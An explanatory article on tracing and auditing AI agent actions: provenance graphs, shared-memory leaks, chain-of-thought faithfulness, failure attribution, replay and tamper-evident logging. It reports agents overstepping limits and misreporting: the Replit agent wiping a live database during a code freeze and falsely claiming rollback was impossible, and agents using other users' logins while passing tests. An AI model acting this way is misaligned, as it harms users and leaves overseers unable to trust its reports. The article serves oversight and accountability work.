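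*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that influenced it. A false note in an agent's memory may cause an action without supporting any conclusion. An investigator who follows only the sources the agent cited would miss that note, so a search for affected people has to trace everything that influenced the action. The paper's review of 71 works found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance.

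It also helps to know how a process used the data. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) explains that database researchers call this *how-provenance*. They distinguish it from *where-provenance*, the place a value came from, and *why-provenance*, the source records that justify it. In Maria's case, how-provenance would show that the sales report counted the contacts. The company could then tell the managers that their total was 412 too low, instead of only that it might be wrong.

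The best speed measurements come from *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs. Its benchmark timed searches for the later runs affected by a changed input, up to five steps away. On an artificial graph with 10 million links, 99% of searches finished within 45.5 milliseconds. With 100 million links, the figure was 168 milliseconds, rising to about 2 seconds when 32 clients searched at once. Real investigations will be slower, because in these tests the data was already in memory and the graph was complete. Even so, search time clearly wouldn't prevent an operator from tracing an action within minutes.

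Collecting all the links is harder because an agent may write a file that an unrelated program reads hours later, and a log of the agent's tool calls won't include that read. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks processes and files from inside the operating system's kernel and links each written file to the programs that later read it. An earlier tool, AgentSight, connects an agent's exchanges with its model to events on the computer but doesn't specify that link.

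Recording at this level can also fail without anyone noticing. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) tested several recorders built for security investigations. One of them, CamFlow, slowed the file test by 45% and the network test by 55%, and still lost 95% to 96% of its log entries. Its graph of the file test nevertheless had 192,000 nodes, so a graph can be large even when most of the log is missing. eAudit, the only efficient system that lost no entries, didn't build a graph.

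### When the graph implicates everyone

A search can leave people out because a link is missing, or include people whom the action never affected because a link is false. Agents make false links more likely. Maria's agent may have read all 9,000 contacts to find the duplicates. If it did, then strictly speaking everything it wrote afterwards depends on all 9,000, and a search that starts from an error in any one of them would return everything the agent did that day. Warning everyone found this way would be useless to most of them.

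Retro and Warp suggest recording dependencies on smaller pieces of data and checking whether the relevant piece changed. Another remedy is to look for independent support. If one of the 19 customers had already phoned to cancel, that appointment would have been cancelled anyway, so the investigator can take it off the list. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies this test to errors in an agent's memory. Its method traces every later step that may depend on a faulty memory, then drops those with trustworthy support from elsewhere.

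Including too many people at first and removing some later is safer than starting with a short list. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to a precedent in databases, the Delete and Rederive algorithm, which first deletes every result that a change might have affected, then restores those that still follow from the remaining data. The survey suggests widening the set to check when effects are uncertain. For people, this means keeping one list of those whose records certainly changed and another of those who might be affected. The company can contact the first group at once while it checks the second.

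### Effects outside the logged systems

The company can trace an effect only as far as it was logged. One of the three managers may have copied the wrong total into a presentation or photographed the screen. The log can show which manager and when, but no index lists the people who saw the presentation. Similarly, the company knows the 19 addresses the cancellation emails were sent to, but not who reads the shared mailboxes or whether anyone forwarded a message.

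The search can list the points where data left the logged systems, with a person or organisation to ask at each. In Maria's case, those points are 19 emails and three views of the report. An export would be another, and perhaps the most serious, because a spreadsheet of customers can remain unchanged after the database is corrected. Retro has a similar feature for people who relied on wrong output. If a repaired command would have printed something different, Retro emails the user a comparison of the two versions.

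Server logs often miss what happens on users' own devices. When a malicious script runs in someone's browser, the server can't tell whether the script or the user made an edit. Warp offered a browser extension that recorded which one did. In a test where the script changed nothing, Warp still flagged all eight users who had visited the page when they didn't have the extension, but flagged none when they did. A system can therefore avoid overlooking affected people despite gaps in its log, if it flags anyone it can't rule out.

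A company also can't search another company's systems on its own. If Maria's company used an outside calendar service, its records would end with the request to cancel 19 appointments, and the company would need the service's help to find the two engineers.

### When an agent's memory carries data between users

An agent that serves many people often saves notes from one task for use in later ones. Suppose Maria's agent saves the rule "contacts with the same office email address are duplicates". A week later a colleague asks it to tidy another list, and it applies the rule. Maria's task has now affected the colleague's customers, but the search will find them only if the log covers the agent's memory like other data, with an entry each time the agent writes or reads a note.

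*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how such notes affect later users. In one example, a user tells an agent for hospital data that "last year" means the past 12 months. Another user later asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year, and the agent answers 2 instead of 0. Across three datasets, well-meant notes like this changed the result in 57% to 71% of test runs with the model GPT-4o. The researchers had picked notes likely to cause errors, so the rates don't show how often this happens in practice. Many of the errors were plausible wrong answers, which a user has no reason to report.

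Removing personal conventions before saving a note reduced the rate from 57% to 6% for a shared Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the hospital databases, where the notes also contained program code.

Shared memory can hold passwords as well. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that share a store of 763 logins from 99 simulated users. It distinguishes three events: a user's credential reaches an agent working for someone else, the agent uses it, and the account's data changes. Each event affects a different set of people, and the sets differ greatly in size. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the memory search returned another user's login. The agents rarely used it; one model did so in 0 to 3 of 60 runs.

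When the store lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's, each of the seven models used the wrong login in at least 28 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. In a comparison of otherwise identical notes, naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. The owner's name has to come from a reliable source, because a note with the wrong name restored much of the misuse.

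A search that starts from write sets would miss some of these victims, because most of the misuse of email accounts was reading someone else's messages, which changes no data. Checking whether the task succeeded doesn't help either, since in 29 runs the agent passed the official test while using another user's login. In one of those runs, it bought earbuds with that person's saved card. Each log entry therefore needs to record which account the agent used, for reads as well as writes, so that an investigator can check whether it belonged to the user who gave the task.

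Owner information also gets lost inside memory systems. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a system that extracted a fact from a user's private note (that she was meeting someone at 3pm) and stored it without an owner. The system treated facts without an owner as shared, so anyone could read it. The developers caught the bug before it reached outside users and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner across. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes another system, in which an agent could fetch another group's memory if it had the memory's identifier. The system had correctly identified the agent but never used its identity to check the request. The developers fixed this the next day.

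*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which any one of three simple controls could block the direct leaks. These were separating each user's store, filtering notes by owner, and checking the owner of each search result. Letting the model decide who can see what is less reliable. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shared by several users and found that even leading models failed to reliably restrict information to the people entitled to it.

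Deleting a bad note may not be enough if it has already spread, because the agent may have turned it into summaries, rules or other notes. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair everything derived from such a note. They point out that a single path is enough to prove an attack works, but recovery has to cover every place where the agent might reuse the information.

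## Establishing why the agent acted

People whose data an agent has changed will want to know why it happened as well as what was lost. In Maria's case, a colleague who asks "Why did the agent delete my contacts?" could get four different answers, each resting on different evidence:

| Sense of "why" | Possible answer | What the log must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instruction the agent followed | Maria asked it to remove the duplicates | The exact wording of every instruction, who gave it and when, and a link to the action |
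| What information it had seen | Two contacts shared an office email address | The complete input to the model before each step, with the source of each part |
| What reasoning it wrote down | "Same address, so probably the same customer" | The reasoning text, saved at the time |
| What would have changed the outcome | Told to remove "my duplicates", it usually leaves colleagues' contacts alone | Enough saved state to run the task again with one thing changed |

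All four answers can be true at once. If the log is complete, the company can look up the instruction and the information within the minutes that tracing should take. Finding out what would have changed the outcome takes an experiment that may last hours or days, and the company shouldn't make the six colleagues wait for it.

Besides the user's requests, an agent can receive standing instructions from the operator and tasks from other agents, and it may treat text in an email or web page as a command. The log therefore has to label the source of every piece of text in the model's input. The source can also change how a model treats the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user,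 a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

Audit code can omit this information even when the design calls for it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail that links each action to the request that triggered it and the reasoning behind it, but its example code records only the time, the session, the function's name, the phase and any error. In Maria's case, that code would omit both her instruction and the model's reasoning.

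Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. Wang and colleagues' record of a tool call includes how its output affected later steps. Saving the agent's complete input lets an investigator rule out any company record the agent never received, but it doesn't show which of the records it received influenced its action.

### The Replit deletion

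In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. By 18 July, he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

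Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent nevertheless wiped the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr says it hadn't realised that the test version and the live app shared a database.

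In its first message about the loss, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. In a later message, it named the command it had run, "npm run db:push", and gave panic as the reason. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Replit's quick-start documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback covers database changes.

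Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began to separate test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. These changes came too late for Lemkin's next freeze, which the agent broke on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin posted that tools like Replit have no way to enforce one.

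Some of the agent's statements about the incident are much easier to check than others. Masad's confirmation and Lemkin's messages support its admission that it deleted live data against instructions. The rollback disproved its claim that recovery was impossible. No log could confirm that the agent "panicked", but a log could test the reported cause. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive command after its database queries came back empty. Time-stamped query results would show whether events happened in that order. If the queries came back empty only after the command had run, the stated motive is wrong. If they were already coming back empty, something else had gone wrong first, and investigators still need to find out what.

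SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, though press reports described its false claim about the rollback as a lie. A record of the model's input would show whether the claim contradicted something the model had read or was a guess. Lemkin considered both possibilities and later told Fortune (2025) that the right response would have been to challenge the claim.

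Even the human accounts leave unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr links them to the code freeze, but The Register quotes the same remark from a video about the agent's other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. A log of his exact instructions would show what he had forbidden and when.

An agent's account of its own actions should therefore be checked against the record, and this includes the confession that PocketOS's agent wrote. The account can still provide leads, such as a command to search for. But if Lemkin had accepted his agent's statement about the rollback as fact, the data might have stayed lost.

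### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is better evidence of why an agent acted than a later explanation, because the model wrote it before the damage and not in response to an accusation. It may still leave out factors that influenced the action.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1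 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a false reminder of their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

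These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. An investigator can't treat any of these figures as the chance that a particular piece of reasoning is complete.

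Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A log that keeps only the agent's replies therefore omits much of what the model wrote about its influences. Storing the reasoning also raises a privacy question about who may read it.

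Agents get much of their information from tools, so the most relevant test comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, clues to a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. The same clue appeared sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the result of a tool call.

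All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a chain of emails, than when they read a plain summary. An agent that reads someone's inbox and then acts faces both disadvantages.

Asking the model to name its sources didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete for user messages. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for signs that an answer followed the user's preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning raised the score slightly when the clue was in the user's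 message, but made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool.

Both 2026 studies cover only models with public weights, and they test answers to questions, not irreversible actions. In the tool tests, the researchers wrote the tool call instead of letting the model choose it. Even so, the studies give operators good reason to log the tool results, because the model's reasoning may not mention the result that changed its decision. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses reasoning as evidence test whether it represents the model's decision. It adds that reasoning can accurately describe that decision and still be wrong about the facts.

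### Finding the faulty step in a log

An investigator usually knows from the start which step did the damage. Finding the earlier step that led to it is harder, and researchers have tested how well language models can do this. The first widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 logs of failed tasks. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Human experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

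The best method in the original study named the right agent 53.5% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for finding the right step, at 25.5% on one of the two sets of logs and 8.8% on the other.

Part of the problem was the logs, which held what each agent produced but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the 184 cases for this reason. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete records, then removed parts of each record to see how much accuracy fell:

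| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system details (task, prompts, tools, design) | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the task | 67% | 33% |

Complete records helped more than being able to rerun the task. These figures are for cases where the investigating model also had the correct answer to the failed task. Without it, accuracy with reruns fell to 61% for the agent and 28% for the step. The researchers used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may well do better.

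Specialised systems have improved on some of these results. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures whose causes its developers had either planted or confirmed through reruns. On Who&When, that model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a system that could run code and tests scored 0.833 for agreement with human experts on software tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts scored 0.929 with each other. But that system sorted failures by type, such as an agent's mistake or a defect in the task, which doesn't require finding the exact step at fault.

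High scores can also come from quirks of the benchmark. *Who&When Pro*, a successor with 12,326 failures, replays part of a successful run and then inserts an error. It keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the right answer is known with unusual confidence. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on runs of one of the benchmark's agents had learned to look for where the agent's reasoning stopped. These models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but their scores fell by up to 99 points when relevant reasoning was added after that point in the run. A company's own logs won't contain the same cue.

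A log may contain several faulty steps rather than one. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a set of 148 logs in which people marked 841 errors, an average of more than five per log. Which error to blame depends partly on what each agent was supposed to do. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the second agent's step. When their experts first judged the logs independently, their agreement score was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model's choice of a single faulty step is therefore a suggestion about where to look first.

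### Replaying the run

Reading finished logs can also mislead, because something that often appears before a failure may not have caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of simulated attacks on agents. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an online service, but so did the attacks in 84.6% of all test cases. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the researchers built the tests, and is little evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

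To test for a cause, an investigator can return to the moment before the action, change one thing and let the agent continue. For example, they might remove a suspect note from the agent's memory or correct an earlier error. A separate run with the note replaced by harmless text of the same length may also help, in case the amount of text affects the agent's behaviour. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the same principle to grade diagnoses. It changes the step identified as the cause, reruns the task and checks whether the outcome improves.

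The restored state has to match the agent's history. If an error had already damaged the database, deleting the error from the history but starting from the damaged data creates a situation that never existed. To measure the error's full effect, the rerun has to start before the error.

A faithful rerun needs:

- the complete input to each call to the model, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and notes from memory
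- the exact versions of the model, the agent program and every tool, with their settings
- every tool result, and a copy of the files and databases as they were at the starting point
- the clock times and random numbers that the software used

The rerun must happen in an isolated copy of the system, or the agent may send the same email or payment again. Stored tool results are enough only while the agent repeats its original steps. If it tries something new, the copy needs a working version of the tool. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs the new steps where it can and otherwise has a model predict their results, though predicted results are weaker evidence.

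Even with all this, the same model may act differently the second time. A language model's software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, and one different word can lead to a different tool call later. Operators can turn this randomness down to zero, but a hosted model may still vary because small rounding differences can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, and they couldn't get it on the one they tried.

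The software around the model can also make a restored run differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from a simulated task in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same moment matched each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data had omitted the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position, every copy matched the original.

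Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, and so would checking only the final result, which was the same in every run. An investigator should therefore first rerun the task unchanged and compare each step with the original log.

### From a single cause to a rate

Because an agent's choices vary, one rerun proves little. If the agent deletes the colleagues' contacts in the original run but not in a rerun with a different instruction, the new wording may have made the difference, or the agent may just have chosen differently. The remedy is to run both versions many times. Let p₀ be the share of unchanged reruns that end in the harmful action and p₁ the share after the change. The estimated effect of the change is

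p₀ − p₁.

Suppose Maria's company reruns the task 50 times with each of two instructions. The agent deletes colleagues' contacts in 40 runs (80%) with "Remove the duplicates from the customer database" and in 5 runs (10%) with "Remove my duplicates". The wording makes a difference of 70 percentage points. With this many runs, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way.

The unchanged reruns are essential because an agent whose later choices are random can succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* gives a step full responsibility if at least one of several replacements for it turns failure into success. But an agent that causes harm in 80% of runs has a 67% chance of avoiding it at least once in five attempts, even if the replacements make no difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the whole distribution of outcomes before and after it resamples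 a step. It also has a method for dividing responsibility among interacting steps, although its developers have validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

A rate shows how an agent tends to act in a given situation, but it doesn't establish what caused the harmful action in a particular run. Maria's agent left the colleagues' contacts alone in 10 of the 50 unchanged reruns, so the broad instruction didn't make the deletion inevitable. The deletion may also have required several causes together. If the deletion tool had accepted only contacts that Maria had entered, the rate would have fallen from 80% to zero. We can't split the blame between the wording and the tool into shares that add up to 100%, because changing either one would have prevented most of the same deletions.

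## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

An investigator who searches a log, or reruns a task from it, needs the log to be complete and unaltered. Someone may change or remove an entry after the system writes it, or the system may fail to log an action. An operator has to deal with these failures separately, because the cryptography that exposes a changed entry can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

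In Maria's case, an administrator who wanted to hide the damage could change the number of deleted contacts in the log entry from 412 to 340. But if the agent had deleted the contacts through a connection that the logging system didn't cover, the log would have no entry for the deletion.

Protection against alteration is still rare. Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the approaches to agent safety and auditing that they surveyed.

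### Linking entries with a hash chain

The simplest protection is an append-only store, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. This stops an agent with ordinary access from altering the record of its own actions. But the store's administrator may be able to switch the restriction off, and an outsider who receives a copy of the log can't tell whether that happened.

A hash chain lets the outsider check. A hash, the fixed-length code calculated from data, takes up 32 bytes with the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 code. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

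h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash.

The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The administrator changes "412" to "340" in entry 2.

| i | Entry | Hash in the log | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
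| 1 | Maria approves the deletion of 412 contacts | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent deletes 412 contacts (now "340") | b93a | 04df |
| 3 | The agent reports that it has finished | 52f8 | e6a1 |

An auditor who recalculates the hashes gets 04df for entry 2, but the log contains b93a, which reveals the edit. If the administrator replaces b93a with 04df, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets e6a1 instead of 52f8. Removing entry 2 or swapping it with another entry also produces a mismatch. So does erasing personal data for a legitimate reason, which a later section covers.

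The auditor's software must convert each entry into the same bytes as the recorder did, because a different order of fields would change the hash. Sharif's draft format therefore prescribes one way to write each record in JSON, a common text format for data. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format instead, partly because JSON allows several ways to write the same number.

### Cut-off endings and rewritten histories

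A hash chain doesn't reveal whether entries have been deleted from its end. If the administrator deletes the last of three entries, the remaining two still match their hashes, and nothing in them indicates that a third existed. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, found this problem when they tested the log of their system for agents from different organisations. Their check caught every changed entry but missed deletions from the end.

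A chain doesn't reveal a complete rewrite either. The administrator can edit entry 2 and then replace all the later hashes with 04df and e6a1. Every entry now matches its hash, so an auditor who has only this log will find nothing wrong.

Both kinds of tampering become detectable if someone outside the company already holds the latest hash. Suppose the company sends 52f8 to an outside auditor as soon as the agent finishes. If entry 3 later disappears, the log will end in b93a instead of 52f8, and if someone rewrites the history, it will end in e6a1. The auditor doesn't need to see any entries beforehand, so sending the hash discloses nothing about the contacts.

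Sending the number of entries as well lets the auditor see that a log has become shorter. In Sharif's draft, the closing record of each session should include this number and must include a combined hash of the session's records. The draft recommends storing that hash in a separate append-only system.

A hash protects log entries only once it has been sent outside the company. If an operator sends one hash a day, an insider has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries, so it makes sense to send one right after any action that is hard to undo.

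### What a signature adds

A digital signature shows whose key signed an entry. The recorder creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered entry.

Maria's company has the signing key. Nguyen and Husain sign every entry with the organisation's key, and they acknowledge that anyone who holds it could construct a false history that passes every check. Signatures therefore protect the company against intruders and most of its staff, but they don't protect Maria's six colleagues against the company. Nian and colleagues' scale for evidence integrity doesn't capture this difference, because its top level is a signed record, whether or not an outsider holds a copy of the hash.

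Which part of the system signs also matters. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives each agent its own key. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another internet draft, has the log's operator sign instead, so that an agent can't forge its own trail. Sharif's draft recommends a separate recorder with its own key for agents whose identity an outside authority has confirmed. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. That is plausible if an outside company runs the recorder, but less so if the agent's operator does.

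In some tools, "signed" means a weaker protection. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software for controlling and recording what agents do. According to its tutorial *Audit Logging & Compliance*, the toolkit's file log protects each entry with an HMAC, a code that depends on a secret key. The same key creates and checks the code, so anyone who can verify an entry can also forge one. This is fine when a company checks its own files, but it proves little to an outsider.

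### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A plain hash chain is inefficient for checking a single entry. To confirm that the record of Maria's deletion is in a log of a million entries, an outsider may have to process every entry, or at least every hash, between that record and the last hash the company published.

A Merkle tree makes this check much smaller. The recorder hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries, the calculation is:

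- a = H(e(1)), b = H(e(2)), c = H(e(3)), d = H(e(4))
- p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)
- root = H(p, q)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and two hashes, a and q. The outsider calculates b from the entry, p from a and b, and the root from p and q, then compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. One of Maria's colleagues could use such a proof to check the entry about their contacts without seeing entries about anyone else's.

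The outsider also needs to know that the company hasn't replaced the whole tree since it published the root. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this with a "history tree", from which the log's operator can prove that a newer version still contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor kept the root of the four entries above, and the log has since grown to eight. The operator supplies s, the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the auditor checks that

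H(old root, s) = new root.

If someone had changed entry 2 in the meantime, nobody could realistically find a value of s that would pass this check. Other log lengths need a few more hashes but work the same way. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach could prove that an event was present with 3 kilobytes of data, while a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

A transparency log is an append-only log, usually run by someone other than the company whose records it holds. The company submits a signed record, or only its hash, and gets a receipt. In the architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz, the company can't later deny that a registered record existed or what it contained at the time. Public logs of websites' security certificates already work this way.

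The operator of the outside log might show different histories to different people. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the roots they have received and demand proof that these belong to a single history. They also point out that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, however good its mathematics, because an operator can safely change an entry if he knows that nobody will check it. Detecting tampering also requires at least one honest auditor.

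Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With roots published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second, conflicting history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

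The hash chain missed changes to the last event because the format stores each event's hash only in the next event. The Merkle trees caught these changes in the test, but an intruder who controlled the whole computer could also rebuild the newest tree. After such a break-in, detecting that the end of the log was cut off still requires a copy stored elsewhere.

Microsoft's toolkit builds a Merkle tree and can produce proofs. Its tutorial advises operators to publish the root for outside auditors, which they have to arrange themselves. The tutorial also includes sample code for keeping the log in a database, but the integrity check in that code is a placeholder that always reports success. An operator who copies the code without finishing the check will never be warned that the log has been altered.

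### A blockchain or an outside witness

An operator that wants to publish its hashes can send them to a transparency log, to a timestamping service that certifies when it received a hash, or to an auditor who keeps copies. It can also write them to a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Agent Flight Recorder, the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, can group events into batches and write one 32-byte hash per batch to a blockchain, so no event data becomes public.

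The cost depends mostly on the network. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the researchers estimate $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter events before their hash became public. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. The estimates combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees, which vary a lot.

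The main argument for a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on a witness they both trust. Anyone who has the event and its proof can check them against the public ledger, even if the operator has gone out of business. This argument seems even stronger for affected third parties, who had no chance to agree on a witness.

Still, a blockchain removes less of the need for trust than it seems to. Outsiders rely on the operator to tell them which ledger account belongs to it. The ledger contains only a hash, so if the operator loses or withholds the event, the hash proves only that some record existed. The operator can also delay publication, which goes unnoticed unless somebody is watching. With or without a blockchain, a customer of Maria's company would depend on the company for the log entry, and can judge whether a witness is independent after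 the event as well as before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a transparency log or timestamping service may be better where two parties have agreed on an auditor. They didn't test a blockchain against any of these. A signed log with an outside witness therefore looks like the sensible default, perhaps with a second, unrelated witness for the most serious actions. A blockchain is worth considering for companies that expect disputes and can't agree on a witness.

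### Actions that never reach the log

All of these methods protect only what the recorder receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of Agent Flight Recorder, because the chain and the trees remain valid even when an action bypasses the recorder. Aegis, by Yuan and colleagues, also doesn't cover calls made outside the software it monitors. Commercial audit logs have also had faults that left out some actions, so an operator should test a vendor's log before relying on it.

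The best remedy is to put the recorder on the only route to the service. If a gateway holds the database password and the agent doesn't, the agent can reach the database only through the gateway, which records each request. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found, so a recorder that covered only PocketOS's approved tools could easily have missed the deletion.

For every action that changes something, a recorder should also write two linked entries, one recording the intent beforehand and one recording the outcome afterwards. If the agent crashes during a deletion, the log will still contain at least the intent. Sharif's draft requires both entries for high-risk systems.

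An intent without an outcome means that the result is unknown, not that the action failed. To find out what happened, an investigator has to compare the agent's log with the service's own record:

| Intent in agent's log | Outcome in agent's log | Action in service's log | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | Yes | The action ran and both sides recorded it |
| Yes | Missing | Yes | The action ran, but the reply or the outcome entry got lost |
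| Yes | Missing | No | The request never arrived, or the service rejected it without logging it |
| Yes | Success | No | One of the two logs is wrong or incomplete |
| No | Missing | Yes | The action bypassed the recorder |

The last row is the most important for completeness, because such an action wouldn't appear in the agent's log. An operator shouldn't wait for a complaint before looking for one. A program can compare the agent's log with the service's every night and list every change that appears in only one of them. This works only if the service keeps its own record and that record distinguishes the agent from the people who use the same account.

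Crashes also leave gaps in the record. Sharif's draft requires the agent to add an error record when it resumes, so that the gap is visible. If a session never closes properly, the monitoring system should add a closing record with the outcome "failure". This outcome applies to the session as a whole, so every deletion in it may still have succeeded.

### When the log is unavailable

Recording the intent first is useful only if the agent waits for confirmation that the entry is safely stored. For actions that are hard or impossible to undo, the gateway should refuse to act until it has that confirmation. Sharif's requirement for high-risk systems implies this rule. If the log is unavailable and an agent is only reading data, the gateway can let it continue and hold the entries until the log is available again, unless the read could disclose information.

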